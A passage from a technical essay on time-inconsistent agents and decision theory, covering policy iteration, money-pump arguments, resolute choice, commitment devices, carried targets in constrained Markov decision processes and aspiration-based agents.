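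For the agent with two users, policy iteration can alternate for ever between two policies. Starting from "always A", it switches to B because B scores 9 if A follows. But the new policy is "always B", which scores 0. The next round switches back to A for the same reason, and the cycle repeats.

If policy iteration does stop, it has found an equilibrium, since no player can then gain by changing its action alone. Lesmana, Su and Pun (2022), in *Reinventing Policy Iteration Under Time Inconsistency*, judge the method by this standard for problems without a last step, and find both merits and shortcomings. They propose an alternative, backward Q-learning, which aims for an equilibrium when the agent discounts non-exponentially. They compare it with other approximate forms of policy iteration in two gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves from square to square. The inconsistency in these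 tests comes from discounting, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents with an outer objective.

For problems with a last step, backward policy iteration updates the players in reverse order, as in the two-bet example, where the second stake was settled before the first. Each player responds to its successors' new policies instead of their old ones, so a single pass is enough if the agent knows the environment. An agent that learns from experience has to repeat the pass as its estimates improve.

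He and Jiang describe a related method for deciding when to stop. Each player first assumes its successors will replan naively, and adjusts its choice. It then assumes they have made the same adjustment, and adjusts again, until no player's choice changes. In discrete time with a last step, this leads to the same equilibrium as backward induction.

Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, prove a stronger guarantee for continuous-time problems in which the objective includes a bonus for randomising, measured by the entropy of the agent's choices. Their version of policy iteration converges to an equilibrium at an exponential rate, although individual rounds can still make the policy worse. They could not assume that an equilibrium existed, so they showed that the scores from successive rounds get close enough together to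 force convergence.

An entropy bonus can also help in the two-user example, but only if it is large. Suppose each player may randomise and adds τ times the entropy of its own choice to its score. Policy iteration then converges to the fair coin if τ is above 4, and otherwise keeps oscillating between the users. The bonus also changes the objective, so the result is in general an equilibrium of the modified problem, not the original one.

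### Several agents, and objectives that move with the state

When several anticipating agents affect one another, each has to predict the others' choices as well as its own later ones. Possamaï and Rossato study such games in continuous time, where each agent values a nonlinear function of its expected outcome. In equilibrium, no agent gains by deviating from its strategy given what the other agents do, and no later self of any agent gains by deviating given how that agent will continue.

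Possamaï and Rossato show that finding an equilibrium for N agents means solving 3N linked equations, each of which works backwards from the final outcome. If the agents are alike and very numerous, each can respond to the population as a whole, and three equations are enough. They prove that the equilibria with N agents approach this simpler solution as N grows, and they calculate how fast. For this proof, they assume that the large-population game has only one equilibrium, which is a significant restriction because such problems can easily have several.

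An agent's objective can also depend on its current state. The investor in the two-bet example stakes 10 whether it is rich or poor, which seems unrealistic. Suppose instead that it starts with wealth of 100 and multiplies the variance by 2.5 divided by its current wealth. The multiplier is still 0.025 at the start, but the second player now stakes a tenth of its current wealth. The first player anticipates this and stakes about 9 instead of 10, because a larger first bet would also make the second one riskier.

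The two players now apply different objectives to the same second bet. To choose well, the first player has to predict what the second player will do in each later state, then evaluate the continuation by the first player's objective, with the multiplier fixed at 0.025. One value per state is therefore not enough. The agent needs a value for each combination of the state where the bet takes place and the state whose objective is used to evaluate it.

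Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo develop a dynamic programming method for such objectives in continuous time. Earlier work had mostly shown that a sufficiently smooth solution to the right equations gives an equilibrium. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo also prove the converse, that every equilibrium corresponds to a solution, and their equations do not require the solution to be smooth. As in Hernández and Possamaï's uniqueness result, the agent cannot control the volatility, so the method does not cover an investor who chooses how much risk to take. It does extend to non-exponential discounting, because adding a clock to the state turns an objective that changes with time into one that changes with the state.

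## Whether such agents can be exploited

If someone can make offers to an agent as its ranking of options changes, the agent may pay for something and then pay again to undo it. Philosophers and economists call a series of offers that exploits this a money pump.

### One treat and two children

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother with two children and one treat that she cannot divide. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright.

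Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected numbers of treats for the children, Abigail and Benjamin. Suppose the mother maximises min(J₁, J₂) minus the amount she expects to pay. Giving the treat to either child scores 0, because the other gets nothing. Tossing a fair coin to decide who gets it gives each child 0.5 expected treats, which scores 0.5. If a stranger has the only coin and charges 0.01 for a toss, she accepts, because 0.49 is better than 0.

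Suppose the coin picks Abigail. If the mother re-evaluates at this point, handing over the treat scores 0 again and another toss scores 0.49, so she pays again. She will do this as often as the stranger offers. Judged from the start, the first toss gives each child a 0.5 chance of the treat and later tosses don't change that, so her score after n tosses is 0.5 − 0.01n. After fifty tosses it is 0, the same as if she had handed over the treat without tossing.

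With the minimum inside the expectation, she would never pay at all, since one child gets nothing in every run.

To be sure that the mother buys every toss, the stranger has to raise the price slightly with each offer. She then expects each toss she buys to be her last. If she knows that more offers are coming at the same price, she is indifferent between tossing now and planning to toss later. If the price is falling, she waits for the last offer and pays once. The money pump also needs a pause between the toss and the handing over, because that is when she re-evaluates.

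### What foresight changes

The precommitted mother plans a single toss, pays 0.01, hands over the treat and scores 0.49.

The anticipating mother gets the same score if she knows which offer is the last. Suppose there are ten offers. At the tenth she will pay, because 0.49 is more than 0. At the ninth she knows that she will pay at the tenth whatever she does now, so paying for a toss now would only cost her another 0.01. So she refuses the ninth offer, and all the earlier ones for the same reason.

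This assumes that she obeys the coin when she is indifferent between the children. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, point out that the dilemma gets worse if she slightly prefers one outcome. Suppose she adds 0.001 × J₁ to her score. She will then give Abigail the treat after the last toss, even if the coin picked Benjamin. The anticipating mother foresees this, so she buys no toss and gives Abigail the treat, whereas the replanning mother pays for every toss and then gives Abigail the treat anyway.

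Foresight also protects her less if nobody knows which offer will be the last. Suppose the stranger rolls a ten-sided die after each offer and leaves if it lands on 1. The mother expects to pay at every later offer. If she refuses now, there is a 10% chance that there won't be another toss, which lowers the worse-off child's expected share from 0.5 to 0.45. She therefore pays 0.01 now to avoid losing 0.05, and does the same at every later offer for the same reason. On average she pays ten times and scores 0.40, even though the stranger knows no more than she does.

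### A detour that costs five minutes in every case

An agent can also suffer a sure loss when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems* (Osogami and Morimura, 2012) describes a traveller going from A to C who learns how heavy the traffic is only on reaching B or B′.

| Route | Minutes in normal traffic (probability 0.8) | Minutes in busy traffic (probability 0.2) | Mean |
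|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 120 | 72 |
| A, B′, C | 70 | 80 with probability 0.8, otherwise 160 | 75.2 |
| A, B′, B, C | 65 | 125 | 77 |

The traveller minimises the mean travel time, subject to a limit on the risk of a very long journey. If X is the total time, the limit is

10 × log E[exp(X/10)] ≤ 130.

The left-hand side is known as the entropic risk measure, and has the same form as the generalised means that dynamic programming can optimise. As a constraint, however, it works like the minimum success rate in Space Traders. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the limit is equivalent to

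E[exp(X/10)] ≤ e¹³ ≈ 442,000.

This is a threshold on the expected value of a second cost, exp(X/10), which grows exponentially with the length of the journey. For a journey of 160 minutes, this cost is about 8.9 million.

At the start, the best plan is to go to B′, then through B if traffic is normal or straight to C if it is busy. Its mean time is 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 96 = 71.2 minutes. Its expected second cost is about 356,000, which is within the limit because the 160-minute journey has a probability of only 0.04.

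A replanning traveller who reaches B′ in busy traffic applies the limit again. The 160-minute journey now has a probability of 0.2, which raises the expected second cost of the direct road to about 1.8 million. This exceeds the limit, so the traveller takes the detour through B. In normal traffic the traveller also takes the detour, as planned. The route is therefore always A, B′, B, C, which takes 65 minutes in normal traffic and 125 in busy traffic, five minutes longer in each case than driving straight to B. Remembering the past doesn't help, since these totals already include the ten minutes spent on the way to B′.

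An anticipating traveller foresees the detour and drives straight to B, which takes 72 minutes on average, only 0.8 minutes more than the precommitted traveller's average. In Space Traders, however, it was the anticipating agent that ended up with a dominated plan.

Osogami and Morimura give two conditions that together guarantee consistency. First, if the objective rates one plan at least as high as another in every possible next state, and higher in some, it must also rate that plan higher one step earlier. Expected return meets this condition. Second, a plan that satisfies the constraint now must still satisfy it in every state the plan may reach. A cap on the longest possible journey meets this condition, because new information can only rule journeys out. A cap on an average does not, because the overall average can be below the cap while the average on one branch is above it. If a constraint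 fails its condition, some objective will make the problem inconsistent, and if an objective fails its condition, some constraint will do so.

As a repair, they also propose imposing the risk limit from the start on every state the plan may reach. This rules out the 71.2-minute plan and leaves the 72-minute route through B.

Osogami and Morimura warn that an inconsistent agent could lose an unlimited amount of money to a consistent one. They support this with an analogy to a story by the psychologist George Ainslie, in which a woman with hyperbolic discounting sells her winter coat cheaply every spring and buys it back at a high price every autumn. The loss in their own example is much smaller. The owner of the road from B′ to B could charge a toll, since in busy traffic that road is the only way to stay within the limit, but the traveller then reaches C and the journey ends. An agent can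 be exploited indefinitely only if it keeps returning to the same situation, as the mother does after each toss.

### Gustafsson's pump for the independence axiom

If a stranger exploits the mother by hiding later offers from her, this may show only that she was badly informed. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defends expected utility theory with money pumps that rule out this explanation. The agent knows the whole arrangement in advance, and the exploiter uses no information that the agent lacks.

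One of these pumps targets agents that violate the independence axiom. Let ApC be a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers BpC to ApC. The agent starts with BpC, and the exploiter proceeds as follows.

1. Before the lottery, the exploiter offers to replace BpC with the same lottery minus a small fee, payable whatever the result. If the agent accepts, there are no more offers.
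2. If the agent refuses, the lottery takes place. If it gives C, the agent keeps C.
3. If it gives B, the exploiter offers to exchange B for A.

An agent that anticipates its later choices knows it would accept A at step 3, so refusing at step 1 amounts to choosing ApC. If the fee is small enough, it would rather pay and keep BpC. It could have kept BpC for free by refusing both offers, so it is worse off by the fee whatever happens.

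The earlier agent with two users and the objective J₁ × J₂ has preferences of this kind. Let A be returns of (4, 4), B be (0, 10) and C be (10, 0), with p = 0.5. Any expected fees are subtracted from the score. The agent prefers A to B, but BpC scores 25 and ApC scores 14. The anticipating agent will therefore pay a fee of 10 at step 1 to get a score of 15 instead of 14.

A replanning agent loses no money to this pump because it expects to refuse at step 3 and so refuses at step 1. An older kind of pump works better. The agent starts with ApC, and the exploiter charges 10 to swap A for B before the lottery, then another 10 to swap back if the first branch occurs. The table gives each agent's score from the start, after fees.

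| Agent | Gustafsson's pump | Exchange and change back |
|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 25, pays nothing | 15, pays 10 for a better plan |
| Replanning | 14, pays nothing | −1, pays 10 or 20 for the plan it already had |
| Anticipating | 15, pays 10 for the plan it already had | 14, pays nothing |

Gustafsson extends the argument to agents that prefer A to B but are indifferent between ApC and BpC. An agent with a pass mark can have these preferences. In the earlier example with a pass mark of 0.5 and two equally likely branches, the second branch always succeeds. Suppose the exploiter sells success in the first branch for 0.1. The purchase is pointless at the start, but the agent will make it if it reaches the first branch, at an expected cost of 0.05. An agent that anticipates this will therefore pay 0.02 at the start to have the later offer withdrawn.

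The argument assumes that a small enough fee does not reverse a strict preference, and that a rational agent does not knowingly pay for what it could keep for free. Gustafsson also assumes separability, which means that the choice at step 3 depends only on what can still happen. Finally, the agent must predict its later choices by backward induction. This last assumption is fairly weak here, because the agent's first choice ends the decision problem and it never has to trust its own judgement after a mistake.

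A common objection to arguments from exploitability is that they would also count against an agent that simply wants more money. Suppose someone offers such an agent larger and larger sums, but takes everything back, plus a fee, if it never stops accepting. The agent might accept every time and end up with a loss. Gustafsson replies that an agent with foresight would see that accepting every offer leads to a loss, so doing so cannot be rational.

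### Whether past risks still count

Machina rejects separability. In his view, a risk that the agent has already borne still matters, even if the bad outcome did not occur. The mother's toss gave Benjamin a 50% chance of the treat, and that chance still counts even though he lost. Giving the treat to Abigail completes a plan with expected returns of (0.5, 0.5).

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain why such a mother would not toss again. If she tossed again only when Abigail won, Abigail's overall chance would be a quarter and Benjamin's three quarters. If she tossed again after either result, their chances would be equal, but she would have paid for two tosses to get the equal chances that one provides. She is again evaluating the whole plan, which prevents both the repeated tosses and Gustafsson's pump.

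Dekel and colleagues show that this approach conflicts with backward induction in games, because other players cannot work out such an agent's next move only from what lies ahead. They also need to know what it planned to do in branches that did not occur. Segal's alternative approach derives the first ranking from the later ones, rather than the reverse. In the mother's case, it replaces each result of the toss with that result's own score of 0, so the toss is worth nothing and she never pays. This makes her consistent, but she no longer cares about giving the children equal chances.

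Gustafsson thinks the mother is no counterexample to expected utility theory. If her preference is rational, then a child receiving the treat fairly and a child receiving it unfairly are different outcomes, and she prefers the fair one. She could get a reward of 0.5 for giving the treat to the child picked by a fair toss. If the state records the toss, she then maximises ordinary expected return by paying once and stopping. This works for the mother, but it replaces min(J₁, J₂) with a different objective, so it does not protect an agent that still maximises min(J₁, J₂).

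Finer descriptions of outcomes can also undermine the pumps. Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, notes that a pump needs the same outcome to appear at several points in a decision problem. If the description of an outcome covers everything the agent cares about, including how it got there, such a problem may be impossible. He suggests testing decision rules on an agent that cares only about money. Agents with fixed reward functions are close to this case, since the designer has settled what counts towards reward, so Schwarz's argument gives little reason to think they are safe from exploitation.

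Machina's reply is also more convincing for some objectives than for others. Bradley and Stefánsson accept it for fairness, where having had a chance can benefit someone who then loses, but not for risk aversion, because a past chance event does not change which risks the agent can still avoid. The traveller stuck in busy traffic at B′ gains nothing from the fact that traffic might have been normal. They would instead let a risk-averse agent value a plan differently depending on when it learns the facts. An agent that maximises f(J) cannot do this, because it always gives the same score to two plans with the same expected returns. As with Bryce's plan, the agent has a better reason to count the other branches if J is an average over many actual runs.

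Hill (2020) argues that the standard definition of dynamic consistency is mistaken, and that a better one removes the conflict with alternatives to expected utility. His argument concerns ambiguity, where the agent does not know the probabilities, so it does not directly apply to an agent that knows all the probabilities and still reverses its ranking.

### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed another defence, called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts a plan at the start and follows it, even when it would otherwise choose differently. In Gustafsson's pump, the agent refuses both offers and pays nothing.

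Gustafsson finds six accounts in the literature of how an agent could do this, and thinks none of them answers the money-pump argument.

- The agent acts against its current preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because that preference already takes into account everything the agent cares about.
- The agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan. In that case, the original preferences were the problem, as the argument claims.
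- The agent becomes unable to deviate. Gustafsson doubts that adopting a plan can have this effect. If something else can, it is an extra option, and the exploiter can choose a case where it costs too much.
- The agent has a second-order preference for steadfastness. Gustafsson replies that this belongs among its ordinary preferences.
- The agent cares about keeping to its plan for its own sake. Gustafsson sees no reason to care about a past decision once the reasons for it have gone.
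- The agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to leave it. This doesn't help at step 3, where it does prefer to leave.

Gustafsson's doubt about the third account applies only to agents that deliberate again. It relies on people still feeling able to break a plan they have made. A program that computes a policy once and then looks up each action never forms a later preference that it would have to act against. An agent that re-evaluates and has to turn itself into such a program still faces the objection about cost.

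Thoma, in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), questions whether acting against a preference between gambles is irrational. In her example, Frieda prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. But once she learns that her ticket is among the 11 in 100 that could win the $1 million, she prefers a certain $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If she foresees this change, she will pay a little at the start to bind herself to the $5 million gamble. Whichever ticket comes up, she then has less money than if she had taken that gamble without paying.

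Thoma's answer depends on Frieda's ends. If only outcomes matter to her, the sure loss is a real failure. But her preferences between gambles are then not ends she has to serve, so within limits she may act against them and take the gamble without binding herself. If gambles matter to her in their own right, she is serving her current ends at every step, and the loss does not show that she is irrational. She does not have to adopt separable preferences in either case. A designer who specifies f(J) treats expected returns as mattering in their own right, so on this view an anticipating agent that pays the fee is not irrational, although the designer may care only that it loses the fee.

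In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends the anticipating agent by arguing that whether the free plan was available to it depends on what an agent is. If an agent is a series of selves, each of which controls only its own choice, then no self could have chosen the free plan. The selves are like two players in a game who each respond sensibly to the other but end up with a result that both like less than another possible one. If instead an agent is a single thing that lasts through time, the free plan was available, but the agent can also choose resolutely and follow it. Buchak sees no good reason to combine the two views by requiring the agent to treat its later choices as fixed and also blaming it for missing the free plan.

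Gustafsson replies that the free plan is out of reach only because of the agent's own preferences, which are what he is criticising. He also rejects the comparison with games such as the prisoner's dilemma, because the players in those games want different things, while the selves in a money pump all have the same preferences. This is only partly true for an outer objective. Both selves of the two-user agent maximise J₁ × J₂, yet in the first branch the earlier self prefers (0, 10) and the later one prefers (4, 4).

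### What an exploiter needs

A replanning agent is the easiest to exploit. The exploiter must know how the agent's ranking will change and be able to make offers before and after the change. The exploiter does not need secrecy, as long as waiting for a later offer is not cheaper for the agent. The total loss depends on how often the same situation recurs. Gustafsson cites experiments in which people did not let themselves be pumped continuously, and suggests that people who revise their preferences have learned their lesson. An agent with a fixed objective does not revise it, so these experiments offer little reassurance about such an agent.

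To exploit an anticipating agent, the exploiter has to announce a later temptation that the agent believes in, and then charge a fee to remove it. Even a very small temptation can be enough. In the two-user example, the exploiter could offer (0.1, 0.1) instead of (4, 4) in the first branch. The later self would accept, because (0, 10) scores 0 and (0.1, 0.1) scores 0.01. Judged from the start, accepting would reduce the score from 25 to about 0.25, so the agent would pay a fee worth up to about 24.7 in score to prevent it. The exploiter never has to deliver anything, but must know the objective well enough to set the fee, and must control which options the agent will have later. If the agent can block later offers itself, the exploiter can charge no more than the cost of blocking them.

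Neither method works on a precommitted agent whose plan covers every offer. The exploiter would need an offer that the plan does not cover. If the agent responds by making a new plan from its current state, it is replanning and can lose money in the same way. If it refuses all unforeseen offers, it is safe from them but also misses the good ones. An exploiter who knows more than the agent, for instance that a coin is biased, can still win money from it, but could also win money from an agent that maximises ordinary expected return.

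## How an agent can bind its later choices

An agent that foresees its own re-evaluations may be willing to give something up to prevent them. The value of commitment is the difference between the score of the best plan at the start and the score the agent reaches if it stays free to re-evaluate. In Space Traders, with deterministic plans and a threshold of 0.88, the precommitted ship takes 14.5 units of time and the anticipating ship takes 19.9, so commitment is worth 5.4 units. If both ships may randomise, commitment is worth only 2.8 units, because the precommitted ship takes 11.2 units and the anticipating ship takes 12 + 2 = 14. The anticipating ship must take the indirect route out to meet the target, since it knows that from B it would teleport with probability 0.8 and succeed with probability 0.88.

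The ship has to obtain its commitment at A, because once at B it prefers the direct route home, which saves 2.1 units, and would give something up to escape the commitment. A replanning ship would also benefit from committing, since its probability of success would rise from 0.81 to 0.9, but at A it would give up nothing for the commitment because it expects to follow its plan anyway.

### Removing options, fixing the policy or changing the objective

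An agent can bind itself by removing options that it would later misuse. With a threshold of 0.88, closing the direct route home is enough. Removing the wrong option can make the trip longer, however. With a threshold of 0.8, a ship that anticipates its later choices takes the indirect route out and teleports home, which takes 12 units. If it dismantles the teleporter at B, it will fly home directly from there, so its best plan becomes "direct, direct", which takes 12.61. It must also close the direct route home to achieve the precommitted plan's 8.5.

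An agent can also fix its policy in advance by storing it as a table of actions, but it then cannot respond to surprises. Suppose the pirates leave, and the direct route home now succeeds with probability 0.98. The ship still takes the slow route, although flying direct both ways would succeed with probability 0.882.

The agent can also stay free to re-evaluate but use a different objective later. A suitable objective always exists, because any policy is optimal for a utility function that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action agrees with that policy (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*). But such a function is just the table in another form. Changing the later objective is more useful if the change keeps its original purpose. *Time-consistent conditional expectation under probability distortion* (2018) does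 this for agents that distort probabilities, by redefining the later problems so that they are consistent with one another and match the precommitted problem at the start. *Dynamic Approaches for Some Time Inconsistent Problems* (2016) also aims to recover the value of the original plan. It argues that solving the game between an agent's successive selves does not really solve the original problem, because the game usually has a different value at the start.

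### Carrying a target

An agent that optimises a nonlinear function of expected return can keep to its plan by storing the expected return it still has to achieve, which at the start is the whole target. At each step, it assigns a target to each possible next state so that the average of these targets, weighted by the states' probabilities, meets the current target. When it reaches one of those states, it keeps only that state's target.

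McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, calls the stored number a "value demand". An agent in state s with demand v chooses an action a, and a demand v(s′) for each possible next state, such that

r + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′) ≥ v,

where r is the reward for the action. If there is discounting, γ multiplies the sum.

In Space Traders, the debt is a required probability of success, which starts at 0.88. Lost ships contribute nothing, so the ships that reach B must meet the whole requirement. If the ships fly direct from A, only 90% reach B, and each of those needs a success probability of 0.88 / 0.9, or about 0.978. The direct route home succeeds with probability 0.9, which is no longer enough.

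| Route from A | Success owed at B | Fastest way home that covers it | Total mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| indirect | 0.88 / 1 = 0.88 | direct | 12 + 7.9 = 19.9 |
| direct | 0.88 / 0.9 ≈ 0.978 | indirect | 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5 |
| teleport | 0.88 / 0.85 ≈ 1.035 | none | – |

The ship therefore flies direct from A. When it re-evaluates at B, the indirect route home is still best given its current debt. Backward induction works again because the ship finds the shortest time for each combination of state and debt, instead of for each state alone.

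The debt depends on the ships that did not arrive, unlike the running total of past rewards that Moghimi and colleagues add to the state for inner objectives.

A debt also removes the ship's reason to toss its coin again, whichever way the first toss lands. A ship that randomises at A can assign a debt of 0.85 to the result that selects teleporting and a debt of 1 to the result that selects the indirect route, because the expected debt is then 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.88. After the toss, "teleport, indirect" is the fastest plan that covers a debt of 0.85, and "indirect, indirect" is the only plan that covers a debt of 1.

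If the objective depends on several expected returns, the agent may have to keep track of a target for each. The agent that maximises J₁ × J₂ for two users starts with a target of (5, 5), which it splits into (0, 10) for the first branch and (10, 0) for the second. In the first branch it must then get the second user a return of 10. The alternative of (4, 4) is tempting because its product is higher within that branch, but it gives the second user only 4.

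An investor who dislikes variance can use the same method. *Non-linear PDE Approach to Time-Inconsistent Optimal Stopping* (2015) fixes the expected value inside the nonlinear function and solves the resulting constrained problem with one extra state variable. In the earlier example with two bets in a row, the best value to fix is a mean gain of 11.25. The investor then aims for an expected total gain of 21.25 if it wins 18.75 on the first bet, and 1.25 if it loses 6.25. The second bet must therefore add 2.5 on average after a win and 7.5 after a loss, which requires stakes of 5 and 15, the same as the precommitted investor's.

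### Limits in constrained decision processes

In a constrained Markov decision process, an agent maximises one expected return subject to limits on others. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that the only optimal policy for such a problem can stop being optimal at a later state. Chong, Miller and Adaska work through his example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). With probability 0.5, the process enters region 1, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the agent chooses between region 2, which earns $10 per step, and region 3, which earns $20 per step but where the process spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

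At the start, region 3 is not allowed, because the overall share would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 15%, which is above the 12.5% limit. If the agent applies the same limit again at y, region 3 is allowed, because 10% is below the limit.

Chong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the original policy is still optimal at y if the limit there takes the other branches into account. Let L be the original limit, p the probability of reaching y, and m the average share of bad time in the other branches. The limit at y is then

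L + (L − m) × (1 − p) / p.

In Haviv's example this is 0.125 − 0.075 = 0.05, which rules out region 3. The ship's debt follows the same rule. If L is a 12% limit on losses, the limit at B after a direct flight is 0.12 − 0.88 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 2.2%.

The adjusted limit can also become so loose that it has no effect. Chong and colleagues imagine someone who wants to limit the expected share of time they spend broke to 30%, and whose plan leads to 20% if they don't win the lottery. If the probability of winning is 1 in 1,000, the limit after a win is 0.3 + 0.1 × 999 = 100.2. A share of time can't exceed 1, so the winner may squander everything. Chong and colleagues conclude that the form of the limit is wrong. This criticism is fair if the limit concerns one person's prospects, but less so if it concerns how many people in a large population go broke.

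Haviv preferred limits that must hold in every run, such as a cap on the longest possible journey. These limits cause no inconsistency, but no policy can meet one in his example, because half of all runs enter region 1. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what the agent can influence, which at y means regions 2 and 3. The agent then chooses region 3 both at the start and at y. This restores consistency but gives up the original limit, since the overall share of bad time is 15%.

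In *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022) keep the original limit and add its current level to the state. After each chance event, the agent may raise the level in some branches and lower it in others, as long as the average change is zero. At the end, every run must be within its own final level. For a ship that flies direct from A, a starting level of 0.12 would rise to 1 if the ship is lost and fall to about 0.022 if it arrives.

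The resulting policy is optimal for every combination of state and level. An agent that solves the problem again from its current state and level therefore has no reason to leave its plan. An earlier method achieved consistency by using the whole probability distribution over states as the state, but this distribution is usually too large to compute with.

*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) treats the limit as a budget that an operator can change while the system is running. The policy uses the state and the current budget to choose an action and the next budget. It passes the same budget to every possible next state, whereas McMahan's agent can require more from some states than others. Carrara and colleagues tested their method on simulated spoken dialogue and autonomous driving.

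### Promised values and attainable sets

Economists use carried targets to design long-term contracts. *Recursive contracts in non-convex environments* (2025) traces the standard method to Spear and Srivastava in 1987. Suppose an employer owes a worker a certain expected utility. In each period the employer provides some of it and promises a further amount for each event that may follow. A promise-keeping constraint requires the utility provided now plus the discounted average of the new promises to equal the amount owed. *Contracting over persistent information* (2020) uses both promised utility and beliefs as state variables for contracts in which one party controls what the other learns. Marcet and Marimon, in work first circulated in 1994, proposed carrying Lagrange multipliers instead, which measure how much slightly tightening each constraint would reduce the best achievable value.

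An agent has to know its attainable set in each state to avoid promising more than it can deliver. It can compute these sets by working backwards from the end, where the set contains only zero. The set for an action is the action's expected reward plus the average of the next states' sets, weighted by the probability of reaching each state. The set for a state contains every expected return the agent can get by randomising over its actions.

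At B, the ship's attainable set is a triangle with corners at (1, −10), (0.9, −7.9) and (0.85, 0), one for each way home. For a direct flight from A, the ship multiplies this triangle by 0.9 and adds (0, −5.5). The new corners are (0.9, −14.5), (0.81, −12.61) and (0.765, −5.5), the results of the three plans that start with a direct flight.

Vamplew and colleagues note that methods of this kind would find the best plan in Space Traders, but they see two remaining problems. First, existing algorithms did not always identify which action in a later state fits the plan the agent chose at the start. A carried target provides this information. Second, the sets vary in size from state to state, which makes them hard to approximate with a neural network.

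In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) combine backward computation with a carried target in designs they call aspiration-based agents. The user specifies a convex set of acceptable expected totals, such as ten pieces of fruit for no more than one euro each, and the agent acts so that its expected totals fall within the set, without trying to maximise any of them. The aim is to avoid the extreme and unintended behaviour that can result from maximising a badly specified reward.

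Attainable sets can have complicated shapes, so one method approximates them with simplexes. If there are d totals, it chooses d + 1 reference policies and uses their expected totals as the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle when d is 2. As the agent moves, a target point keeps its position relative to the corners. With one total, the simplex is the range between the lowest and highest attainable values. If the target for an action lies 30% of the way up that action's range, the agent sets a target 30% of the way up the range of each next state. The average of these new targets, plus the immediate change in the total, equals the action's target because the ends of the action's range are calculated from the ends of the next states' ranges in the same way.

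Several actions usually fit the same aspiration, so the agent can use safety criteria to choose between them. For example, it can prefer actions that avoid states from which a malfunction could make the environment very unpredictable. The agent then mixes its preferred action with others that bring the expected totals back into the acceptable set. The method guarantees success only if the aspiration is attainable and the environment is finite, is known to the agent and can never return to an earlier state.

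### What carried targets cost

Keeping track of a target during a run takes very little memory, but planning becomes much harder. The agent needs a solution for every combination of state and target, and targets can take a continuous range of values. It must also choose a target for each possible next state, so the number of choices can grow exponentially with the number of next states.

McMahan shows that updating the value of a single state can be as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to find the lowest-cost selection of items with at least a given total value. Each next state corresponds to an item, and the agent demands either a fixed amount of value from it, at some cost, or nothing. Finding the best deterministic policy under a limit on expected cost is NP-hard, while linear programming can find the best randomised policy efficiently. McMahan's algorithm rounds the demands and sets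 them one next state at a time. It finds a deterministic policy as close to the best as required without exceeding the cost limit, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the required precision.

Carrara and colleagues allow randomisation, but their agent still has to solve a small constrained problem for every state and budget. They show that the agent needs to mix at most two combinations of action and next budget, which makes the problem faster to solve. They also prove that an update can magnify differences between estimates, so repeated updates might not converge, although they did in their experiments.

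Using the simplices of Dima and colleagues takes less computation. The agent's work before a run grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions. In simulations with up to eight totals, finding suitable reference policies took fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average, although Dima and colleagues could not prove a general bound.

An agent that can randomise and has a reliable model may not need any of these methods, because it can compute one stationary policy for its start state and follow it. A carried target is more useful if the agent may have to replan on the way. If the direct route home became 98% safe, a ship with a carried target of 0.978 would switch to that route and still meet its original target.

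### Paying not to know

An agent that maximises expected return never loses by learning something for free, because it can always act as it would have without the information. An agent with an outer objective may not act that way once it has the information. Suppose the agent that maximises J₁ × J₂ must choose between (0, 10) and (4, 4) for the first branch without knowing which branch it is in. It chooses (0, 10), for a score of 25. If it learns beforehand that it is in the first branch, it chooses (4, 4), which lowers the score measured from the start to 14. An agent that anticipates this would therefore give up as much as 11 in score to avoid learning which branch it is in.

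The same information can have a different value for each kind of agent. In the earlier example of the traveller with a limit on very long journeys, the best route without traffic news takes 72 minutes on average. If news is available at B′, the precommitted traveller saves 0.8 minutes, the anticipating traveller saves nothing, and the replanning traveller takes 5 minutes longer.

In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong explains that an agent never needs to avoid information if it can bind itself first, because it can modify itself in advance to ignore any information that would do harm. If it cannot modify itself in time, it may do better by not learning something or by forgetting it. In Armstrong's example, an agent that wants to keep an expected utility within a certain range might erase what it knows about its options so that its successor will be inclined to choose at random.

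One suggestion in the discussion of the post is that such an agent might also choose its sources strategically. The agent can't expect any source to raise or lower its estimate on average, but some sources are likely to move the estimate further than others. Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 0.3 and wants its estimate to end up between 0.4 and 0.6. A video that settles the question would move the estimate to 0 or 1. A vague report from someone who has watched the video has a better chance of moving it into the range.

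Armstrong's argument assumes that the agent can ignore information at no cost. It also leaves out other people, who may treat an agent differently because of what it knows. A carried target lets the agent keep to its plan without ignoring any information. In the first branch, the agent whose target is (0, 10) still chooses (0, 10) after it learns which branch it is in, and it can use any other information that helps it meet the target.

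### When an agent preserves its objective

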